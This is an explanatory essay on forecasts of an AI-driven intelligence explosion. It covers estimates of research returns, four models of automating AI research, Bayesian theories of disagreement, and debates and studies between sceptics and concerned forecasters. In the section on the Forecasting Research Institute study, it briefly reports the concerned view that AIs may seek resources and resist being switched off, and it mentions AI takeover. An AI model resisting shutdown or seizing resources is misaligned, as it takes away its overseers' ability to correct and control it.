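Bottlenecks can also make r change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some algorithms than others, which could lead to "growth spurts". An algorithm at half its maximum efficiency can only double its efficiency, so a burst of progress there soon ends unless AI also improves the harder parts. But AI companies can use their growing revenue to buy more chips, which eases the shortage of computing power.

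### Estimates of the return to AI research

If software and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of algorithms has tripled each year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments have also tripled each year. These estimates put r at 1, the border between accelerating and fading progress.

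But people still do much of the research, so we can't tell from r alone whether progress is sustaining its own acceleration today. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other numbers: how much a model's capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when models improve. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

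They then estimate the actual increase. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using its models. That is a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as required. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

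Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate suggests, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the feedback would already be strong enough. The gain per point may also have risen recently above the 9 per cent average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the latest points were worth about 19 per cent each. But technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, each point adds 2 to 4 per cent, and the feedback would have to be three and a half to seven times stronger. Naam's sceptical estimate in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is similar, at five to ten times stronger.

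In 2025, Eth and Davidson were more optimistic about the strength of the feedback. They concluded that it could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research, which means that r could well be above 1. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and a co-author then estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

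Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. AI can become capable of more research tasks, or it can do the tasks it has already taken over with less computing power. He argues that an explosion on a fixed supply of chips requires both to happen fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Capabilities are probably growing fast enough, but efficiency growth is close to the minimum needed. When he ran simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers, 49 per cent ended in an explosion. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than all the other unknowns together, so he considers better data on the efficiency of leading models essential.

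The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an explosion is less likely. Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they find AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress takes more resources than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These findings imply that b is greater than zero, which Eth and Davidson also accept. But progress would get harder even if an explosion were possible. To keep software improving at a constant rate, human researchers would have to multiply their effort by about 1.8 for every doubling of A if r is 1.2, and by about 2.4 if r is 0.8. The growing difficulty is evidence against an explosion only if the required effort grows faster than the software improves.

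Another of Naam's arguments concerns k. Many models of an explosion assume that a company can run huge numbers of AI researchers at once and that each will contribute. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* examines experiments with groups of agents and finds that adding agents often speeds up problem solving but soon stops helping with harder problems. If AI research works the same way, k is much lower than those models assume. Naam says the data are thin, and many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, to a large group of agents.

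### The 2025 workshop and its four models

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a private workshop on the automation of AI research for people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they imagined automation in different ways, four of which the paper describes.

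- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research. It might add 20 per cent to productivity at first, but later it makes research 10, 100 and then 1,000 times more productive. Some tasks are hard to automate, but faster progress soon overcomes them.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over the research in the same way, but the results are too small to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off fairly early.
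- **Amdahl:** AI automates some tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres. The remaining tasks hold back the whole.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI can't do yet. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

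The explosion model corresponds roughly to r above 1 and the fizzle model to r below 1, although a real plateau would be a worse outcome than the equation gives. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of the other two models from Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology essay.

The workshop's main finding about evidence was that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because each group can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. In 2025, for example, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Those who expected fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software tools and would catch up once they had them. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, people who expect fast progress will expect the rest to follow sooner, while those who expect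 slow progress can say that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next obstacle faster.

The participants still wanted better data, and Toner and colleagues list three kinds. One covers broad abilities that AI would need for research, such as completing tasks that take people months, handling messy work with unclear goals, and learning new skills on the job. Another would come from tests of AI research itself, with levels that rise from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. They knew of no tests for the last two levels. Since full automation requires AI to set the direction of research, the clearest evidence for it might appear only shortly before it happens.

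The third kind of data comes from inside AI companies. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring more scientists would probably expect AI to take over engineering first. If it gave more computing power to experiments that AI had designed, its managers would seem to trust AI's research judgement. Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how long companies keep their best models to themselves, and whether researchers continually have to take on new kinds of work, as the expanding-pie model implies. This information shows how people actually use AI, but companies are often reluctant to publish it.

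Some participants shared Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt that skill at AI research would carry over quickly to other work. The model by Cunningham and colleagues allows for progress to accelerate in the abilities that improve algorithms but not in those that matter most to the economy, although discoveries in AI research, such as ways to learn from fewer examples, might help with both. Hanson has similar doubts, even if the gains at Anthropic are real. If AI made programmers much more productive, he would expect total spending on their wages to rise, and it has not noticeably risen.

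A person can also believe that AI is progressing very rapidly without expecting it to transform the economy rapidly. Moll and Imas write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they expect the economy to grow by perhaps 4 to 5 per cent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, not 10 per cent or more. Imas also has doubts about an intelligence explosion. These views are compatible if capabilities can grow very fast without AI research sustaining its own acceleration.

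### Observations that would embarrass each model

METR's finding can't tell us which of the four models is right. In the equation with k at 0.8, where progress eventually fades, the pace doubles if research effort rises by a factor of 2.4. Under Amdahl's law, the pace doubles if AI does half of the work almost instantly. The explosion and expanding-pie models also allow for a doubling. By the rules of probability, evidence that every theory predicts equally well should not change anyone's mind about which is true.

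But each of the models would be hard to defend if certain things happened, even though its supporters would have some reply.

| Model | Observation that would be hard to explain | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does nearly all the research, including choosing its direction, but progress on a fixed supply of chips does not speed up for two years | A few human tasks still hold it back |
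| Fizzle | Software doubles several times in a row, faster each time, with the same chips and staff | These were the easy problems |
| Amdahl | AI takes over a task that supporters had named as the lasting bottleneck | The real bottleneck is a different task |
| Expanding pie | A company takes all the people off a large project and it goes just as well without them | The project was too narrow to need new kinds of work |

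If a few human tasks are holding research back, supporters of the explosion model should be able to name them and say when AI will take them over. A supporter of the Amdahl model who names a new bottleneck each time AI overcomes the old one is describing an expanding pie. Under Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the original work at their old speed, research can't run more than ten times faster. A twentyfold speed-up would therefore show that the work had changed or that people were doing less than a tenth of it.

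One proposed bottleneck is the judgement to choose good research directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This weakens the claim that AI lacks such judgement altogether. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and making single decisions well is easier than planning years of research.

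The workshop's pessimism seems most justified for the dispute between explosion and fizzle. The observations that would settle it can be made only a year or two after AI starts doing most of the research. They also require a fixed supply of chips, which no leading company is likely to have, so researchers would have to estimate how much of the progress came from extra computing power. The other two models are easier to test early. Their supporters can name a bottleneck now, and a company could run a project without people for a few months.

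Experiments could also produce some of the evidence about explosion and fizzle sooner. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models. They see some highly uncertain signs that returns to AI research are large enough for progress to accelerate, and think targeted experiments are the best way to find out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power its teams get, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they propose cheaper versions in which the company varies the number of AI researchers, or asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

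One reader of Ho and Whitfill's post thought it would be better to study the real tasks AI would have to automate and what stops it from doing them, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. Both kinds of study would be useful, because experiments on teams could show how much extra researchers achieve without extra chips, but not whether AI will ever be able to do the last tenth of the work.

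## When disagreement should shrink, according to probability theory

New experiments will narrow the dispute only if people on both sides change their minds in response to the results. Probability theory gives exact conditions under which they should. In the standard account, a person called a Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The starting probabilities are called a prior, and the revised ones a posterior. One theorem is about Bayesians who start with the same prior but see different evidence, and another is about Bayesians who start with different priors but see the same evidence.

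### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other gain common knowledge of their probabilities by telling each other what they are.

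Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one third. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw without being told, and both move to one half.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose John and Mary have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that he gives fast takeoff a probability of 60 per cent and she gives it 5 per cent. John's evidence may differ between the states of the world in which this is common knowledge, but it leads him to 60 per cent in all of them. Someone with the same prior who knew only that the true state was one of these would therefore also say 60 per cent, because their probability would be an average of John's probabilities across those states. By the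 same reasoning about Mary, that person would say 5 per cent. One person can't give both answers from the same prior and the same information, so John and Mary's probabilities can't differ if they are common knowledge.

John and Mary can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann's paper shows. A prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and boxes 1 and 4 are red. Anne learns whether the prize is in the first two boxes or the last two. Ben learns whether it is in box 4. Each knows what kind of hint the other got. If the prize is in box 1, Anne puts the probability that it is in a red box at one half, and Ben puts it at one third. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they still disagree. Once Ben announces his estimate, Anne knows that he has ruled out box 4. If her hint had pointed to the last two boxes, she would now be certain of box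 3, and her estimate would drop to zero. It stays at one half, so Ben can rule out box 3 too, and his estimate rises to one half.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that two people with the same prior will very probably get within a distance ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. This refuted his initial conjecture that people go on disagreeing because such a conversation would take too long. Getting within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 yes-or-no answers, and getting within one point takes roughly 10,000. The calculations are harder. Aaronson found a method for people with limited computing power, but he admits that it is far too slow to use.

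Such a conversation would look very odd. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of existing by 2050, and Alice tells him that she gives them 90 per cent. She should expect him to move to 90 per cent on average, perhaps a little more or a little less. Real people would be surprised if he moved even to 15 per cent. In the AI dispute, Narayanan could safely predict that Kokotajlo's next forecast will be faster than the one Narayanan has just given him. If the two were ideal reasoners with the same prior, Narayanan couldn't predict even whether it would be faster or slower.

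People who reach agreement may still be wrong. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) points out that two experts can agree on an estimate far from the one they would reach by pooling everything they know. It proves that this can't happen when the experts' information has diminishing returns, so that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Information about AI research may not be like that. In the economists' model of self-improvement, progress accelerates if k, the return to research effort, is larger than b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Someone who knew only k and someone who knew only b might agree that the chance of acceleration is 50 per cent, although together they could work out whether progress would accelerate.

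### Whether lasting disagreement is a sign of bias

Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Aumann's theorem bears on real people despite its strict conditions, because most of those conditions can be relaxed. John and Mary need not be certain that they are both honest or that they heard each other correctly. If each thinks there is only a small chance of such a problem, their estimates can differ only by a small amount. They also don't have to be perfect Bayesians. It is roughly enough for each to have a "rational core" that treats the rest of the mind as a source of possibly biased advice, as a sensible chief executive treats reports from subordinates.

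The exception is the common prior, because people with different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson think the differences in priors behind the disagreements we see come from people's tendency to believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. A person's first opinion on a subject also depends on accidents such as mood and how someone first described the question. Anyone who trusts their own first impression more than other people's, merely because it is their own, will keep finding things to disagree about.

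Cowen and Hanson call this dishonest because we readily criticise others for beliefs that flatter them, so when we hold such beliefs ourselves, we break a standard we apply to everyone else. They don't think people are lying.

Aaronson draws a different conclusion from the same theorem. He thinks the assumption of a common prior is "fundamentally misguided", because people differ from the start, not just in their later experiences. Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior and still have no reason to adopt that prior. Cowen and Hanson would ask her where her own prior came from. If she got it through an accident of genes or upbringing that could as easily have given her Bob's, it is hard to see why she should trust hers more. For instance, I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion may seem obvious to one reader and like science fiction to another before either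 has looked at any data, and neither can say much about why.

Aumann's conditions fail to different degrees in the dispute about AI. Common knowledge is partly there, since Kokotajlo publishes his probabilities and his critics read them. But Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for strong AGI, so others have no estimate of theirs to update on. Trust is weaker, because a listener may suspect that a company raising money has a motive to announce rapid progress, or that a well-known sceptic has a reputation to protect. People also make systematic errors, as Aumann himself noted, and each side may put the other's estimate down to such errors. By Cowen and Hanson's reasoning, though, small doubts about someone's honesty or hearing can't explain a gap as large as that between 60 and 5 per cent. People who remain that far apart must have different priors or seriously distrust each other's judgement.

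### When shared evidence brings people together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that evidence can overwhelm different priors in the long run. Their theorem, explained in QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. If neither rules out anything that the other thinks possible, both should be certain that their predictions about the future will converge.

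The lecture includes a simulation of a sceptic and an optimist watching the same coin, which lands heads 65 per cent of the time. The sceptic starts out expecting heads 11 per cent of the time and the optimist 89 per cent. Their predictions for the next toss are still 24 percentage points apart after 20 tosses, but about one point apart after 600. Strictly, a related theorem covers this case of a coin with one fixed bias.

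The condition is easy to break. If one person is certain that a trend in AI progress will last forever, and another is certain that it will end some day, no amount of data will make them agree while the trend holds. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, object that the condition assumes a lot of initial agreement, and that rationality doesn't require people to meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to breaking it when they call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, but they concede that they might be wrong, so they have not put its probability at zero.

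The more serious difficulty is that the theorem is about the long run. People can toss a coin 600 times, but there will be at most one first takeoff. They can repeatedly observe smaller things, such as how fast software improves, but they may not be able to tell accelerating progress from fading progress until much of the improvement has happened. Opinions could therefore merge as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but too late to be useful.

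### How the same evidence can push people apart

In the short run, shared evidence can widen a disagreement even if both people reason perfectly. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose one person gives fast takeoff 60 per cent, which is odds of 1.5, and another gives it 5 per cent. Then an AI system passes a difficult benchmark. The first person thinks this was three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not, so their odds triple to 4.5, or 82 per cent. The second person thinks that systems would have passed the benchmark about now in either case, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and their estimate stays at 5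 per cent. The gap grows from 55 points to 77, even though both people followed the rules of probability.

Now suppose they see a different result, which both think is 20 times more likely under fast takeoff. From their starting beliefs, the first person moves to about 97 per cent and the second to about 51 per cent. A second such result moves them to about 99.8 and 95 per cent. The second result counts in full only if it is new evidence, so two tests of the same skill provide little more evidence than one.

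| Evidence, starting from 60 and 5 per cent | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A result three times likelier under fast takeoff, according to the first person only | 82% | 5% |
| A result three times likelier, according to both | 82% | 14% |
| A result 20 times likelier, according to both | 97% | 51% |
| Two separate results, each 20 times likelier, according to both | 99.8% | 95% |
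| A result 20 times less likely, according to both | 7% | 0.3% |

Two people can agree on what a result means and still end up further apart. If one gives fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance and the other gives it 60, they start 55 points apart. If both think a benchmark result is three times likelier under fast takeoff, they end up 68 points apart, because the same change in odds moves the person at 5 per cent by fewer points. To bring them close together, the evidence has to be strong as well as agreed, but it can point in either direction. For example, a single result that both think is 20 times less likely under fast takeoff would leave them less than 7 points apart.

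In the benchmark example, only one person's estimate changes. Nielsen and Stewart show that two people's estimates can also move apart in opposite directions. This happens exactly when the more confident person thinks the evidence supports the claim and the less confident person thinks it counts against it. In their example, two polling experts learn who won the primaries in a four-way election. One thinks a party has picked its weaker candidate and lowers their estimate of its chance of winning from 42 to 33 per cent. The other thinks it has picked its stronger candidate and raises theirs from 58 to 67 per cent. Something similar could happen with AI if a sceptic suspected that a company had trained its model for a particular benchmark because broader progress had stalled. A high score would then make the sceptic think a fast takeoff less likely.

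People can even start in agreement and end up far apart. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people, one of whom gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and the other 90. Before a fair coin is tossed, both are asked for the chance that either the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or it lands tails and the claim is false. Both say 50 per cent. Once they see the coin, one says 10 and the other says 90. Two people who give the same probability to an intelligence explosion may likewise have opposite reasons for it, which become visible only when they get new evidence.

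Psychologists have long observed this sort of polarisation. In a 1979 experiment, people for and against the death penalty saw the same mixture of studies on whether it deters crime, and both groups became more convinced of their original view. Nielsen and Stewart's examples show that such a result need not come from bias, although many readers took the experiment as proof of it. The examples don't show that any particular person is being reasonable.

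One check separates the two cases. If passing a benchmark would raise someone's estimate, failing it must lower the estimate, and the possible changes, weighted by their probability, must average to zero. Suppose the first person thought that AI had a 90 per cent chance of passing the benchmark by now if a fast takeoff is coming and a 30 per cent chance if not, which is where "three times likelier" comes from. If no system had passed, the same figures would have required a drop from 60 per cent to 18. Someone who would not have accepted that drop cannot justify the rise to 82 per cent.

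People need to agree on what a test means before anyone runs it, because afterward it is very hard to know what result anyone would have accepted. At the 2025 workshop, each group could explain AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard in the way that suited its forecast. To avoid this, each person would write down beforehand how likely a pass is if a fast takeoff is coming and how likely it is if not. If their likelihood ratios differ widely, it is more useful to argue about the reasons, such as whether companies train their models for that test, than about the result. They may still find that the test is too weak to matter, and much of the work on cruxes is about finding better tests.

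### Moving towards an equal, or standing firm

All of this assumes that people know how to read their evidence. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, and have asked what peers should do when they reach different conclusions. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) uses a case from David Christensen in which two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If both are usually right about equally often, it seems odd for either to insist that the other made the mistake.

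In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that a peer's conclusion deserves the same weight as one's own. Otherwise, he says, a person could compare answers with an equally reliable friend over many questions, side with themselves each time, and absurdly conclude from the disagreements alone that the friend had made most of the mistakes. Christensen (2007) leans the same way in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Because we all respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence, he sees other people's disagreement as a chance to improve our beliefs.

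Thomas Kelly argues that the equal weight view discards evidence. If one of two peers has read the evidence correctly and the other has misread it, their positions differ, even if neither can tell from the outside who is right. What they ought to believe still depends on what the evidence supports, and the one who judged it correctly may have good reason to stay close to that judgement. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes a further problem: some peers of the view's supporters reject it, so by its own standard the supporters should believe it less firmly.

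It isn't clear how to give two opinions equal weight. If two people put the probability of fast takeoff at 60 and 5 per cent, they could average the percentages and both move to about 33 per cent, or take the geometric mean of their odds and move to about 22 per cent. If they average the percentages and then both see a result that is 20 times likelier under fast takeoff, they reach 91 per cent. If they see the result first and then average, they reach 74 per cent. With the geometric mean of odds, the order makes no difference.

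Who counts as a peer matters more for the dispute about AI. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who agree about a good deal, are plausibly peers. If they treated each other as equals and averaged their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 (above 50 per cent and about 20 per cent), both would say 35 per cent or somewhat more. Kelly would reply that if one of them has a better argument about, say, how much computing power experiments need, both should move towards that person's estimate instead of the midpoint.

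Superforecasters and AI specialists are harder to compare. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on ordinary events that resolve within months or a few years. Specialists know the systems better, but that doesn't make them good at putting probabilities on events decades away. People who expect AI to matter enormously may also be more likely to become specialists. Neither group has a record of predicting takeoffs. Elga's view also covers people who are better or worse placed to judge than oneself, so the sensible weights could vary with the question. For example, a forecast of how AI will change society needs both an engineer at an AI company, who deserves more weight on whether agents can run experiments unaided, and an economist, who deserves more weight on how quickly hospitals would buy them.

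The two groups' median dates for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were only three years apart, so the distinction between the groups also explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. The larger disagreements are within the professions, between people with similar training, who look most like peers.

If people who disagree about takeoff are equally well placed to judge it, the equal weight view seems to require nearly all of them to give up confident views about it. Elga, who holds the equal weight view, denies that it leads to suspending judgement on everything controversial. One could reply that people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about related matters too, such as what benchmarks measure and whether evolution tells us anything about AI. Each then thinks the other is wrong about a whole group of questions, and has some reason not to regard the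 other as an equal. But this makes it far too easy to dismiss an opponent, and Cowen and Hanson would suspect a prior that favours oneself. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Jonathan Matheson accepts the sceptical result, even for everyday disputes in which it is hard to tell who is better placed and people have shared only part of their evidence.

People can decide more fairly who is a peer by using evidence from outside the dispute. Before comparing estimates of takeoff, two people could look at how well each has predicted AI progress over the past few years, on questions both considered fair beforehand, and settle how much weight to give each other. A good short-term record would not prove that someone is right about the long run, but it is harder to explain away than a disagreement. Without such a record, each side will probably keep trusting its own judgement.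 In practice, people who have debated takeoff at length have changed their views much less than one would expect from either Aumann or Elga.

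## Bringing opponents together to argue

In the best-known debates about takeoff, both sides mostly kept their original opinions, even though they had read each other's work, wrote at length and had no deadline. If discussion alone could bring opponents to agree, it should have done so under those conditions.

### The debates of 2008 and 2021

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Hanson estimated from economic history that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry spread. If machine intelligence caused another jump of that size, output would double every few weeks. Hanson thought such fast growth was possible, but he didn't believe that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that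 most innovations are small, and that farmers and manufacturers had always copied each other and traded. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build a system that improved itself and overtook the rest of the world before anyone could copy it.

Yudkowsky replied that three eras of growth were too few to make a trend, and that none of them involved minds designing better minds. His own precedent was the human brain, which changed the planet far faster than evolution had. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's account of this precedent used concepts that nobody had tested on ordinary cases with checkable answers. They did not resolve this because they disagreed about which past events resemble AI, and more facts about the past could not settle that.

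Nine years later, Yudkowsky and Hanson both found support in the same result. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and beat that version by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky thought this showed how quickly a simple learning method can overtake centuries of human knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task, and that he had never denied that someone could build an excellent tool for a task like that. Neither had named such a result as a test in 2008, so each could fit it to his own view.

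In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Christiano and Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, in an online chat they later published. Chess engines had taken decades to get from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and Christiano saw this as the normal pattern when many people work on a problem. AlphaGo had improved on earlier Go programs much more abruptly. Christiano thought this was because hardly anyone had spent serious money on computer Go before DeepMind, so a rich company could make many easy gains at once. He didn't expect AI research as a whole to be so neglected. Yudkowsky doubted that investors are good at spotting such gains in advance. He also thought that smooth curves often describe the wrong quantity. A language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as the model grows, but people can't tell from this when it will learn to write a working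 program.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's theory made few testable predictions and that Yudkowsky still counted surprises as evidence for it. Yudkowsky complained that people who believe in smooth progress can always look back and find some measure that rose smoothly. Predictions made in advance would have answered both complaints, but the two struggled to find any they disagreed on. Both expected AI to keep improving quickly over the next few years. Yudkowsky's theory is mainly about what happens after AI passes a threshold that nobody can identify in advance, and Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output, can be settled only when takeoff is well under way. They eventually found a smaller question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

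### What adversarial collaboration requires

Scientists have a more organised way to argue, called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on questions, tests or a shared account of their dispute. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, trace the first explicit case to 1988, when two teams designed new experiments together after their earlier ones on goal-setting had given very different results. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later championed the method, which he thought worked better than the usual journal exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder.

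In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's position fairly. Before anyone collects data, they agree on an experiment that can tell their theories apart, and each side says which results would make it less confident in its own. Many teams also use a neutral mediator. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues emphasise in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* that the tests should be decisive.

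Kahneman used the method himself in a dispute about money and happiness. He had found in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising once they earned about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. With Barbara Mellers as mediator, the two men reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth, so both had been partly right. Their dispute had three features that disputes about takeoff lack: it concerned a specific pattern, they largely agreed on how to measure it, and the data already existed.

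McQueen and Müller propose a version for disputes that experiments cannot readily settle. A theory's advocate and its critic first agree on where the theory is weakest and what kind of argument would be an adequate answer. The critic then builds the strongest version of the theory in their own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes. After that, the critic develops objections, which the advocate checks for misunderstandings and tries to answer with ideas the theory already contains. They repeat the last two steps until either the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument answers an objection, or the advocate admits that the theory needs new ideas or revisions.

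McQueen and Müller developed this template during their own disputes about consciousness and the foundations of physics. In one dispute, they worked through a very simple example with a mediator and found that a theory McQueen had helped to develop needed surprisingly many extra terms. In the AI dispute, Narayanan could explain the case for an intelligence explosion to an audience while Kokotajlo listened for errors, and they could then swap roles. By McQueen and Müller's standard, this could succeed even if neither man changed his overall forecast. That is a realistic aim for two people whose views differ so much, but they could improve their arguments for years and still disagree.

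### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

The Forecasting Research Institute applied adversarial collaboration to AI in April and May 2023. In the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other, and some critics, including Alexander, suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results of the 2023 project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Institute released in March 2024. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in Risk Analysis in 2025.

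This time the researchers recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had each put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other 11, whom the researchers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The researchers expected each of them to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, recommended many of them.

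Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for the importance of AI, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators steered most of these calls.

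The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

The gap between the medians therefore shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but little of this change was due to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a milder kind of AI takeover,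 and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one only corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group.

### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much wider than AI.

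The study provides moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the groups' lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics doubt long chains of theoretical steps and think it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the other side expects companies to be careless and AIs with many different goals to seek resources and resist being switched off. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group. Some still felt misunderstood, though, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. The extra reading was also one-sided, since the researchers didn't assign the concerned group a comparable course in sceptical arguments.

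Different expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement. The researchers estimated that the answer to even one of the best short-term questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

Longer-run expectations mattered more. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in well-being because of AI. The median concerned participant gave such outcomes a 40 per cent chance and the median sceptic 30 per cent, so the two groups disagreed mostly about when such outcomes would happen.

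| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures in each column are separate medians, so they need not add up to 100.

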